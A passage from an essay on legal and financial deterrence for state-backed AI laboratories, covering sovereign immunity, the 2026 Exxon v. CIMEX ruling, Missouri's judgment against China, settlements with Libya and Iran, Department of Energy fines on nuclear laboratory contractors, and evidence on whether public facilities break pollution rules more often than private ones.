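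The victim would also have to show a direct effect, which would be difficult because the harm occurred only after the stranger chose to download and misuse the model. If the institute had posted the files on an American hosting service, the victim could point to an act in the United States, but would still have to show that the institute was engaged in commerce. The exception for non-commercial harm would not help, because the institute built the model abroad. The institute would probably keep its immunity, so the 16 million euros would not persuade it to run the tests.

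Whether a foreign military laboratory can be sued depends on what it was doing. If it sells a system to an American company, the sale is commercial. In a dispute over Saudi Arabia's F-5 fighter aircraft, an appeals court treated a contract for repairs and spare parts as commercial but a contract to train and support the air force as public. If the laboratory's drone crashed into a house during a demonstration in Nevada, the owner could sue for the damage, unless the court saw the flight as a policy choice. If its hacking agent shut down an American hospital from abroad, the hospital would face the same obstacle as the refugee in Maryland. The exception for terrorism covers only specific acts, such as hostage-taking and the sabotage of aircraft, mostly by governments that the United States has formally listed as sponsors of terrorism. In the hospital case, the laboratory's chance of having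 to pay is close to zero, so no realistic award would deter it.

### How Congress can remove immunity

Congress can change these results with a new statute. Exxon's case concerned the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated after its revolution. In 1960 Cuba took Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred service stations and gave them to state companies. An American commission valued the loss at just over $70 million in 1969, and the claim now exceeds $1 billion with interest and triple damages.

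On 23 June 2026, by six votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026) held that the Helms-Burton Act itself had removed the immunity of Cuban agencies. Exxon did not also need to meet one of the exceptions in the 1976 Act. Justice Kavanaugh gave four reasons, which he said supported that conclusion when taken together:

- The Helms-Burton Act creates a right to sue any "person" and defines that word to include a foreign state's agency or instrumentality.
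- The American embargo on Cuba makes it almost impossible to show the American commercial link that the usual exceptions require, so keeping immunity would have left the right nearly useless.
- Congress placed these suits under the courts' general power to hear federal cases, not under the 1976 Act.
- The president can suspend the right to sue, which resembles the system before 1976, when courts mostly followed the State Department's view on immunity.

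Justice Kagan argued in dissent that creating a right to sue and removing immunity are separate steps, and that Congress had taken only the first. An early draft of the law had expressly removed immunity, but Congress dropped that provision after the Justice Department objected. In her view, the right to sue was still useful without that provision because it also applied to private companies that invested in Cuba.

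The ruling does not make it easier to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim against a foreign laboratory, because the majority confirmed that the 1976 Act still decides immunity in suits under general laws. An AI statute would need to create its own right to sue and name foreign agencies and instrumentalities among the developers it covers. Even then, a court could decide that the new right makes sense without removing immunity, because most foreign AI is not under embargo and victims of a paid service can often use the commercial exception already. Congress could avoid this argument by stating explicitly that immunity does not apply.

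Legislators would also have to decide whether to include governments themselves. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules LIBERTAD Act Eliminates Sovereign Immunity of Cuban Agencies* (2026) points out that the court's reasoning would not apply to suits against the Cuban government. An AI statute modelled on Helms-Burton would therefore cover a state institute but not a military laboratory.

A court needs power over the particular defendant as well as over the type of case, and the 1976 Act normally supplies both. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* notes that the Act's provision on power over defendants does not apply when a different statute has removed the immunity. An AI law that removed immunity would therefore have to give courts that power itself. States such as California and New York could not pass such a law,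 because the 1976 Act binds state courts too.

Such a right also depends on politics. Successive presidents suspended the Helms-Burton right to sue from 1996 until 2019, so it put no legal pressure on the Cuban companies during that time. A president negotiating with China over AI would have similar reasons to suspend lawsuits against Chinese laboratories if Congress allowed suspensions.

### Britain and China

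Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 gives less protection to separate state bodies. A state-owned company or institute with its own legal identity is immune only if the claim concerns something it did in the exercise of sovereign authority and the state itself would have been immune. This would make it easier to sue a foreign institute over a free release, although the victim would still have to show that an English court was the right place for the case.

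British courts have also been more open to claims over remote harm. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused Bahrain immunity from a claim by two dissidents living in Britain, who said that its agents had infected their computers with FinSpy, the program used in the Ethiopian case. The court did not require the whole wrongful act to have taken place in Britain.

China gave foreign states almost complete immunity until its Foreign State Immunity Law took effect in January 2024. The law allows suits over commercial activity that takes place in China or directly affects it, but courts must consider the purpose of an act as well as its nature. A foreign laboratory with a scientific or national mission could therefore use its lack of a profit motive as a defence in Chinese courts, though not in American ones. The law also lets China reduce the immunity of any state that gives China less immunity than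 Chinese law provides. If Congress removed immunity for Chinese laboratories, American national laboratories might lose theirs in China.

### Suing one's own government

A government's immunity in its own courts follows different rules. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. The act's exceptions include claims that arise abroad and claims over wartime combat, so foreign victims of an American military AI system would usually have no case under it.

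The exception for discretionary functions matters most for a laboratory. In 1947 fertiliser that the government was shipping abroad as aid exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the government was not liable, because the alleged mistakes came from decisions about how to plan and run the programme. Congress later passed a special law to pay compensation.

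To decide whether the exception applies, courts now ask whether an employee had a choice, and if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves policy. How much to test a model before releasing it is probably such a choice, since officials have to weigh safety against cost and delay. The exception does not apply if a binding rule required specific tests and the staff skipped them. Detailed safety rules for federal laboratories would therefore make it easier to sue them, even if the rules carried no fines.

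The Act also rules out both of the main tools Weil proposes for catastrophic risks. The first is liability without proof of fault, which he wants courts to impose by treating the training and use of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected such liability for the federal government in 1972, in a case about damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft. The second is punitive damages, which the Act bars outright. In Weil's drug trial example, victims suing a federal agency would have to prove negligence and could recover at most their 10 million dollars of actual harm, about half of one percent of what he would award them.

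Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the Act does not treat contractors as government employees. A victim could therefore sue the contractor under ordinary state law, which may allow punitive damages. The contractor would have two main defences. One protects a company that did what the government validly authorised it to do. The other, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects the maker of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not.

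Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 made these defences less useful. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, people held in a private immigration detention centre sued over forced labour. The court ruled that government authorisation is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a contractor whose defence is rejected early cannot appeal before trial. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan sued the company responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked on the base. The court allowed the claim because the military had not authorised the lapses in supervision. A laboratory contractor that skipped safety tests on its own initiative would be in a position similar to Fluor's, but one that followed a test plan the department had approved would have a better defence.

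Congress can waive the federal government's immunity the same way it can remove a foreign state's. Kavanaugh relied on a 2024 decision, *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, in which the court let a borrower sue a federal agency for damages over false information given to a credit bureau. The credit reporting law created a right to sue any "person" and defined the word to include government agencies. If Congress put the same definition and a right to sue into one of the pending AI bills, people could probably sue a federal laboratory under it.

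A law that lets people sue a federal agency does not also allow fines against it unless Congress has clearly agreed to them. In the 1980s Ohio sought penalties from the Department of Energy over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly agreed to let states fine federal facilities for past violations. That October Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which made federal facilities subject to fines under hazardous waste law, both to punish violations and to force compliance. Congress did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act, also at issue in the case, so a state still cannot fine a federal facility for past breaches of that law.

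## Whether a judgment against a state gets paid

A victim who wins in court may never be paid. If a company ignores a judgment, the winner can ask a court to seize its bank accounts and buildings. A state's property is harder to seize because it has immunity from execution, which is broader than immunity from suit. The patients in Ohio could therefore win their case against the foreign institute and still collect nothing.

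### What a creditor can seize

American law also treats a state and its agencies differently when a creditor tries to collect. Under the U.S. Code, a creditor can take the property of a ministry or an army only if the state uses it for commercial activity in the United States and a further condition holds, usually that the state has waived its immunity or used that same property in the activity behind the claim. An agency that does business in the United States has less protection. A creditor that won under the commercial activity exception can take any of the agency's property in the country, even property unrelated to the harm. Money that a foreign central bank holds for its own account is immune unless the bank or its government has waived that protection, under *28 USC 1611*.

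Each state body also generally answers only for its own debts, under a rule named after Bancec, a Cuban state bank in a 1983 Supreme Court case. The rule does not apply when the state controls a body so closely that the body acts as its agent, or when treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won an award of about $1.2 billion after Venezuela took over its gold project. Courts found that Venezuela controlled its national oil company closely enough for Crystallex to pursue that company's shares in the American parent of Citgo, a refiner. A judge approved a sale of the shares in November 2025, more than nine years after the award.

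Before seizing anything, a creditor must deliver the court papers correctly. An American court's power over a foreign state depends partly on delivery under the 1976 Act's rules (Congressional Research Service, *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act's Requirements for Personal Jurisdiction over Foreign States*, 2025). If the simpler methods fail, the State Department delivers the papers through diplomatic channels. After a default judgment, the creditor must also send the state the judgment, wait a "reasonable period" and get a court's permission to seize anything.

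These rules favour creditors of developers that do business. If American hospitals pay the institute every month for its model, the injured patients could ask a court to redirect those payments. An institute that only posts free weights may own nothing in the United States, and the Bancec rule would usually stop its victims from seizing the New York accounts of a bank owned by the same government.

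Fines are harder to collect abroad than damages. National courts in the EU enforce the Commission's fines, but the EU treaties limit this to "persons other than States". That would cover a separately incorporated institute but not a ministry. Courts outside the EU generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. Private developers benefit from this as well. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than 90 million euros in total, and it is not known to have paid any of it.

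### Missouri's judgment against China

The closest existing case to a claim against a state AI laboratory is Missouri's Covid-19 suit, which is about masks. One of its nine defendants is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body whose Institute of Automation has built its own large AI model. Another is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which belongs to the Academy.

Missouri sued China over COVID-19 in April 2020. One of its four claims was that the defendants had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, the theory Weil wants courts to apply to advanced AI. A federal judge dismissed the whole case in 2022 on grounds of immunity. In 2024 an appeals court revived only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, because private firms can hoard goods too.

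Missouri then recast that claim under antitrust law, which triples damages, and no defendant appeared in court to contest it. On 7 March 2025, in *Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ordered the nine defendants to pay $24,488,825,457 and made each liable for the whole sum. The judge accepted an estimate that hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue by 2051, added $123 million for overpriced equipment, and tripled the total.

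The $24 billion figure is a poor guide to what a court would award in a contested case. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*, the judge did not discuss how he separated the effect of hoarding from everything else that made the pandemic worse in Missouri. He also treated the defendants as one group, though there was no evidence that the Academy had hoarded anything. The tripled portion of the award may also count as punitive damages, which courts can award against the Academy but not against the Chinese state.

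In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the defendants, all government bodies. Attorney General Catherine Hanaway promised to recover the money "starting with Chinese-owned assets, including farmland", in her office's *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri’s Historic $24 Billion Judgment*. But Missouri can only take what the defendants themselves own, not farmland that belongs to a Chinese company. Property that the six own is immune unless they used it to hoard equipment, and the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) could not identify any asset that would meet that test.

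The Academy, the defendant most like an AI laboratory, would be the easiest target, because any American property it has could be seized if it does business in the United States. Missouri left it off the list, perhaps because the state had served the original lawsuit on the Academy by email, which Chinese law does not let private parties do. In May 2026 another federal appeals court held that an international treaty on serving court papers prohibits email service in China, as IP Update reported. The Academy was therefore also one of the hardest defendants to serve properly.

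Mississippi won a similar default judgment in November 2025, for more than $25 billion. Most of that was a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items. Mississippi had also sued the Academy, but dropped it from the case once the Academy hired a lawyer and seemed likely to fight.

China does not recognise the Missouri ruling, and on 30 April 2025 the Wuhan city government, the Academy and the virology institute responded by suing Missouri and two former attorneys general for defamation in Wuhan. They want public apologies and 356.4 billion yuan, which was about $50.5 billion when Missouri disclosed the suit that December. The court formally accepted the case in November 2026, by which time the claim was worth about $53 billion, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Missouri probably owns nothing in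 China that the plaintiffs could seize if they won.

China's countersuit makes it riskier for Missouri to collect its judgment. If an American court let the state take Chinese government bonds, China could use its reciprocity rule to remove the immunity of American government property in China, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. The federal government would then bear much of the loss.

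The case seems to matter to China's research bodies. In the Wuhan complaint, they say Missouri's accusations have damaged their international cooperation and made it harder to commercialise their research. They are seeking $50 billion and have every reason to exaggerate, but they also spent money on American lawyers. On 31 August 2026 the Academy and Hubei province, through the law firm White & Case, asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决* (2026), an article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. They argued that the court had no power over them, and Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. As of early December 2026, it appears that the court had not ruled and Missouri had not collected anything.

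### How Halkbank avoided a penalty

A criminal case avoids some of these problems because the federal government brings the charges. In October 2019, federal prosecutors in New York indicted Halkbank, a Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran use about $20 billion of Iranian funds in breach of American sanctions. They said the bank had disguised transfers as trade in gold, food and medicine.

The bank argued for six years that it was immune, but the trial judge and an appeals court disagreed. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1976 Act did not protect the bank but left open whether older common-law rules did, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* explains. In October 2024 the appeals court held that those rules did not protect the bank from charges over commercial conduct, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal.

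Halkbank had run out of immunity arguments, but it never stood trial. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to defer the prosecution, which means suspending the charges and later dropping them if the defendant keeps to the terms. The bank paid nothing, and the case was dismissed in June 2026 on foreign-policy grounds.

By contrast, BNP Paribas, a French bank with private shareholders, pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, even though the French president had raised the case with Barack Obama. This difference does not prove that state ownership saved Halkbank, because the two cases fell under different presidents and Turkey may have had more to offer. But the Halkbank case does show that even after courts remove every legal obstacle to a penalty, the executive can give it up in exchange for something else.

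A person's home state can also weaken the effect of a penalty on them. An American court convicted Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank, in 2018, and he went to prison. Turkey put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange in October 2019, the same month the United States indicted the bank.

The government can also make this kind of bargain with private claims, even though they do not belong to it. In January 1981, Jimmy Carter ended the hostage crisis with Iran by agreeing to cancel court orders that had frozen Iranian assets and to move Americans' commercial claims to a tribunal in The Hague. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that July. The claimants could no longer pursue their cases in American courts, but they did rather well because Iran had to keep part of the released money in an account that paid the awards. The tribunal awarded Americans more than $2.5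 billion.

### Why Libya paid and Iran mostly has not

Libya is the standard example of a state that paid. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in all. The agreement was a settlement, so nobody had to enforce a judgment, and it tied each instalment to something Libya wanted:

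| Instalment per victim | Libya would pay when |
|---|---|
| $4 million | the United Nations lifted its sanctions |
| $4 million | the United States lifted its main sanctions |
| $2 million | the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Libya paid the first two instalments of its settlement with the families of the Lockerbie victims. The third depended on the United States removing Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism by a set deadline. The United States missed the deadline, and Libya withheld the money even after it was removed from the list in 2006. It paid in 2008, as part of a $1.5 billion deal that also covered other attacks and restored its immunity in American courts.

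Sudan made a similar bargain at a much lower price. American courts had awarded about $10 billion against it over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Sudan paid $335 million, about 3% of that amount, to settle these and some other claims, and came off the terrorism list in December 2020.

Iran has faced far larger awards. Since 1996 Congress has let American victims sue states on the terrorism list, and by Iran's own count in 2016 the awards against it had passed $56 billion, including about $30 billion in punitive damages. Iran has seldom appeared in these cases and has not paid voluntarily, so creditors have had to look for property to seize, and a terrorism judgment does not let them take all of it. In 2018 the Supreme Court stopped victims of a bombing in Jerusalem from taking ancient Persian tablets held in Chicago. To seize a state's property, such victims still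 need another exception to immunity or a special law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *It Belongs in a Museum*.

Congress passed a law that let victims with judgments against Iran collect about $1.75 billion in bonds that Iran's central bank held through a New York account. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2016, and the money went to victims of attacks including the 1983 bombing of the marine barracks in Beirut. A federal fund has paid out several billion dollars more, partly from penalties on companies such as BNP Paribas. Those payments cost Iran nothing, so they do not deter it.

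The difference arose partly because Libya had an offer under which payment would end the sanctions, while Iran had no comparable offer on the terrorism judgments. The United States had imposed many of its sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and paying the victims would not have removed those. The amount mattered too, since $56 billion is about 20 times what Libya promised. The usual explanation, that Libya wanted to rejoin the world economy and Iran did not, is incomplete, because Iran also wanted sanctions lifted and had agreed to payments to Americans in 1981.

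A government might therefore pay for harm done by its AI laboratory if paying got it something it wanted and the victims' government insisted on payment in return. Even so, the deterrent would be weak. The families of the Lockerbie victims waited 15 years for the first money, and diplomats set the amounts. A laboratory director deciding how much to test a model would have trouble predicting how much the government might have to pay, or whether anyone now in office would still be there when payment came due.

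### The institute's expected penalty

The running example's probability of 0.4 is based on developers paying every penalty. If they pay only half of them, the probability falls to 0.2, and the institute's highest expected fine under the EU AI Act drops from 6 million euros to 3 million. The maximum fine would then have to be above 50 million euros, instead of 25 million, to make the institute run the tests.

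Collection makes more difference to damages. The institute's expected liability for the 40 million euros of harm was 16 million, enough to justify the tests. At a collection rate of one half, it falls to 8 million, which is not enough. Possible immunity also reduces expected liability. If the institute sees a 75 percent chance of losing its immunity claim, and a 75 percent chance of having to pay if it does, it expects to pay 9 million euros and skips the tests.

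## Who bears a fine on a public laboratory, and whether its conduct changes

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who can replace the managers. If a public laboratory is fined, its funder may raise the next grant to cover the loss. The money then moves from one public account to another, and the laboratory carries on as before.

### When the funder covers the loss

Suppose the institute's ministry reimburses a share *s* of any fine. The institute's own expected loss is then

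*p* × *F* × (1 − *s*)

In the running example, the institute's expected fine under the EU AI Act was at most 3 million euros. If the ministry reimburses 80 percent, the institute expects to lose at most 0.6 million, while the tests cost 10 million. The fine would then have to exceed 250 million euros to make the tests worthwhile, compared with 50 million without reimbursement, and no fine would be large enough if the ministry reimbursed all of it.

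Even without a promise from the ministry, an institute that sees an 80 percent chance that the ministry will cover a fine in full has the same expected loss as one that is certain of getting 80 percent back. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation of help a soft budget constraint. He noticed in the 1970s that Hungary's state-owned companies could lose money for years without closing, because the government gave them subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. Their managers had more to gain from bargaining with ministries than from cutting costs.

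Economists later explained that governments find it hard to stop funding a project because, once they have paid for most of it, finishing it is often worth more than the remaining cost, even if the project should never have started. A ministry that has bought its institute a supercomputer is in this position when the institute is fined, because the machine might stand idle if the ministry refused to help.

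Reimbursing a fine weakens deterrence when the funder covers a larger share of the fine than of the precautions that would have avoided it. If the ministry covers 80 percent of both the tests and the fine, the institute compares 2 million euros for the tests with 0.6 million for the fine, which is the same ratio as without reimbursement. If the ministry pays for all of the tests and none of the fine, even a small fine is enough to deter the institute, unless its leaders care more about the delay.

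An organisation can also escape a loss because it owns too little to pay. Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who own less than the harm they might cause ignore the part they could never pay, so they take too little care and have little reason to buy insurance. The institute's expected liability of 16 million euros assumed that it could pay for all 40 million of harm. If it owns only 15 million, a 0.4 probability of having to pay gives an expected loss of 6 million, and it skips the tests. If it owns 30 million, it still could not pay its victims in full, but its expected loss is 12 million, so it runs the tests.

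Many public institutes own little, because the state owns their buildings and computers and they spend their grants within the year. If such an institute loses a large lawsuit, the victims go unpaid or the ministry pays them. Either way, the institute escapes most of the loss.

A laboratory without a profit motive can still care about money. If an institute with a fixed grant of 100 million euros a year had to find 15 million for a fine, it would have to cancel experiments or lose staff, which leaders devoted to the science would badly want to avoid. But the ministry sets the next grant after it knows about the fine, so it could raise the grant to make up the loss.

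### Whether governments mind paying

A government that keeps covering its laboratory's fines might not tell the laboratory to be more careful. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that we can't assume governments respond to costs as companies do. A company's owners keep what the company saves, but politicians do not keep what the treasury saves, and they respond to costs only when voters or organised groups do. A large payment spread over millions of taxpayers may do a minister no harm, while a small scandal may force the minister out.

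Levinson also argued that paying compensation can make a harmful policy easier to carry out. People about to lose their homes to a new road have a strong reason to campaign against it. Compensation takes away much of that reason, and the taxpayers who fund it hardly notice. Similarly, a ministry that quickly compensated hospitals for harm caused by its model might quieten the people most likely to demand better testing.

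Levinson's argument is a more careful version of Weil's claim that officials respond to political incentives. He argued that a payment's effect depends on the politics and that its size is a poor guide to that effect. The law professor Myriam Gilles replied that lawsuits against governments uncover facts and create publicity, which politicians care about. If she is right, a payment works mainly by drawing attention to what happened, and a much smaller one might work nearly as well.

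Officials rarely pay anything themselves. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against the police in 44 large American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Victims received more than $730 million, of which the officers paid about 0.02 percent. The director of a public laboratory could probably expect similar protection.

### Fines on the American nuclear laboratories

Since 1996, the US Department of Energy has fined the contractors that run its nuclear sites. Some of these sites are research laboratories, including Argonne, which now also trains AI models, so their record is especially relevant to state-backed AI developers.

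Liability for damages could not make these contractors careful, because in 1988 Congress required the department to pay for any nuclear accident they caused (*s* = 1 in the formula). In exchange, Congress let the department impose civil penalties on contractors that broke nuclear safety rules, according to *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

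Congress then exempted seven laboratory contractors by name, along with their subcontractors and suppliers. Six were nonprofits, such as the University of California and the University of Chicago. The seventh was AT&T, which ran Sandia National Laboratories without a fee. In 1993 the department extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions. These contractors therefore faced neither damages nor fines for unsafe nuclear work.

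The department still calculated what the exempt contractors would have owed. Jones (2001), in *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations*, told Congress on behalf of the auditors that by February 2001 the department had taken 57 enforcement actions and assessed just over $5.5 million in penalties. It could not collect $1.8 million of that because of the exemption:

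| Laboratory | Exempt operator | Penalties the department could not collect |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | $937,500 |
| Lawrence Livermore | University of California | $395,625 |
| Argonne (two sites) | University of Chicago | $220,000 |
| Brookhaven | Associated Universities | $142,500 |
| Argonne and Brookhaven | Two subcontractors | $92,500 |

The largest of these penalties was $605,000, none of which the University of California paid. It followed an accident at Los Alamos that exposed eight workers to airborne plutonium. Five of them took in detectable amounts, and the university later said that the worst affected could no longer work in radiological areas. The accident was one of the ten worst of its kind in the United States in over 40 years.

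### The case for and against the exemption

The main argument for the exemption was that in 1988 most laboratory contractors received only their costs. A university would have had to pay any fine from its own endowment, and supporters feared that universities would give up the laboratories instead. In 1999 the department added that universities would demand higher fees to cover the risk, and that the higher fees would cost more than the fines were worth. It preferred to cut contractors' fees for poor performance, as its contracts allowed.

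The University of California objected more broadly to financial rewards and punishments. Robert Van Ness, who oversaw its laboratories, told a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *H.R. 723* (2002) that the university ran them as a public service. Its fees came out of money Congress provided for research, so higher fees meant less research. He called the university's reputation its most valuable asset because it attracted good scientists, and said a laboratory with a poor record risked losing funding, staff morale and the trust of its neighbours.

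The auditors thought these reasons no longer applied. By 1999 every major contractor except Stanford could earn a fee on top of its costs, and the secretary of energy could reduce any fine that a nonprofit could not afford. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites, already fined nonprofits at lower rates than companies. Princeton had paid it a $2,000 fine in 1985 after an employee received too much radiation.

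The auditors also found that the department was not using its contracts to punish poor safety. In the 1998 fiscal year, the University of California received 96 percent of its $6.4 million fee for running Livermore, although the department had assessed $313,125 in penalties for violations there. The next year's agreement capped the university's possible loss for poor safety and health at $252,000. At Brookhaven, the department rated the operator's safety performance as good or excellent while radioactive tritium was leaking into the aquifer that supplied nearby residents with drinking water. It eventually replaced the operator.

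Contracts could also cancel out a penalty imposed by someone else. California collected more than $88,000 from the university over hazardous waste violations at Livermore and Berkeley, and the department reimbursed the university. This is a simple case of a soft budget constraint, because the federal government, which owned the laboratories, covered the state's penalty.

By the March 2001 hearing, the department and the university had both accepted an end to the exemption, as long as fines could not exceed the contractor's fee. The department wanted to put the whole fee at risk, while the university wanted to protect the fixed part, which it needed for costs the government did not reimburse.

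### A fee that moved out of reach

The university and the department had already adjusted the university's fee in response to a different penalty. In 1999 Congress created fines for breaches of security rules and did not exempt universities. When they extended the laboratory contracts, the university and the department moved part of the fee from a portion that depended on performance to a fixed portion. The department's contracting officer told the auditors that they did this because the university expected to pay more in fines.

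The university received the fixed portion whether or not it broke the rules, so each fine would still have left it poorer, unlike a reimbursed fine. But it now had less to lose from poor performance in general, and Jones warned that other contractors might do the same if Congress put only the incentive portion at risk. A new fine could then weaken the department's other main way of influencing a laboratory.

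Congress ended the exemption in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, for contracts signed after it became law. A nonprofit contractor's fines are now capped at the total fee it receives in a year, which protects university endowments. In 1999, Stanford took no fee for running its accelerator laboratory because it considered a fee inconsistent with its role as a university, and Princeton could earn only $10,000 for running its plasma physics laboratory. On those terms, the cap would be zero for Stanford and $10,000 for Princeton. Like the EU's turnover-based fines, the cap is lowest for the organisations least interested in making money.

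Modest fines could still work for a contractor with a larger fee, because the department pays for precautions. Los Alamos cost about $1.3 billion to run in 2000, and the university could earn a fee of $8 million. The $605,000 penalty was less than 0.05 percent of the laboratory's budget but about 7.5 percent of that fee. If the department pays for extra safety work and the university pays its own fines, the university has a financial reason to do the work. The remaining obstacle is that safety work takes money and time away from research.

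### Whether the exemption made laboratories less careful

The figures do not show that exempt contractors were less careful than those that had to pay. In fiscal year 1999, exempt contractors accounted for about 32 percent of the combined budgets of the department's main contractors. By February 2001, they and their subcontractors had received about 32 percent of the penalties. If having to pay made contractors much more careful, the exempt ones should have had a larger share of the penalties.

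Budgets are a rough measure of risk, though. Some exempt laboratories, such as Fermilab, mostly run particle accelerators and handle little nuclear material, so the exempt contractors may have had a worse record for the amount of nuclear work they did. The department also penalised only a small share of the rule breaches it found. By 1999 it had identified more than a thousand but issued only 33 notices of violation, partly because it often took no action when a contractor reported and fixed a problem quickly.

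The university responded to violations even though it was exempt from fines. Livermore stopped work at its plutonium facility for several months after breaches of the rules that prevent an uncontrolled nuclear reaction, and retrained the staff. After the 1998 enforcement actions, the university disciplined senior staff as well as workers. It also reported nearly all of its violations itself, although it gained nothing from the reduced penalties that the department offered for doing so.

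These responses did not prevent further accidents. In 1998 the department criticised Los Alamos for repeated problems and inadequate corrections. It took action against the laboratory again in 1999, and the plutonium penalty followed in 2001. Other contractors paid fines and still repeated their mistakes. Westinghouse, which ran the Savannah River site in South Carolina, faced three enforcement actions in less than a year.

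A comparison of violations before and after 2005 would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published one. It would be hard to interpret, because new operators that included private companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007.

### Pollution by public and private facilities

American environmental law provides better evidence, because it applies the same rules to thousands of public and private facilities that do similar work. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by Konisky and Teodoro, compares public and private ownership among 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and among 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities.

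They expected public facilities to break the rules more often, for two reasons. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility has to persuade elected officials to raise prices. A public facility also risks less by breaking the rules. Regulators hesitate to punish other public servants, and an agency is more likely than a company to get a court or legislature to overturn a penalty. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier.

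The results mostly matched these expectations, after adjustment for such things as the size of the facility and the poverty of the surrounding county:

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Air: any violation in a year | 9 percent more likely |
| Air: serious violation in a year | 20 percent more likely |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14 percent more |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 29 percent more |
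| Air: fine, once a facility is in violation | 20 percent less likely |
| Air: any punishment, once in violation | No clear difference |
| Drinking water: formal action, once in violation | Slightly less likely, possibly by chance |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were in violation in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase means roughly one extra violator per hundred facilities. When the study included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant.

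The evidence on enforcement is weaker than the evidence on violations. Only the difference in fines under the Clean Air Act was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the difference for water utilities still matters because their data cover almost every utility of that size. The difference is therefore accurate for those years, but it could still be due to chance in which cases came up.

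The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson asked instead whether facilities improve after a regulator acts against them. They used monthly records from six states, from September 1997 to January 2016, kept under the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities discharge into rivers and lakes. Their sample contained 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities. Of the government-owned ones, 1,346 were municipal sewage plants and 441 were other facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants.

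The University of Kansas' summary of the research, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, reports that enforcement reduced later violations at the government-owned facilities but had no detectable effect at the private ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only profit-seeking organisations responded to punishment. The summary suggests that "non-financial and institutional forces" may motivate the managers of public facilities.

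### How both studies can be right

One study measures a facility's usual record, and the other measures its response to punishment. Suppose a public plant breaks its limits in 12 months out of every 100 and a private plant in 8. After an enforcement action, the public plant's rate falls to 9 and the private plant's stays at 8. The public plant has the worse record throughout, but only it responded to the enforcement.

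A low chance of punishment could help produce both results. If public managers do not expect regulators to act, they take fewer precautions and are more surprised by enforcement, while private managers may already have adjusted to the threat. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied private paper mills and found that a fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year, mainly because other plants took the regulator more seriously. Earnhart and Jacobson's finding for private facilities concerns only the facility that was punished, so it does not show that penalties have no effect on companies.

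Differences between the facilities explain some of the rest. Sewage plants, which made up three quarters of Earnhart and Jacobson's public sample, broke their discharge limits more often than private facilities. They also faced enforcement more often, which does not fit the idea that regulators are always lenient with governments. Some of their violations were probably beyond the managers' control, since a city's sewage plant cannot turn sewage away.

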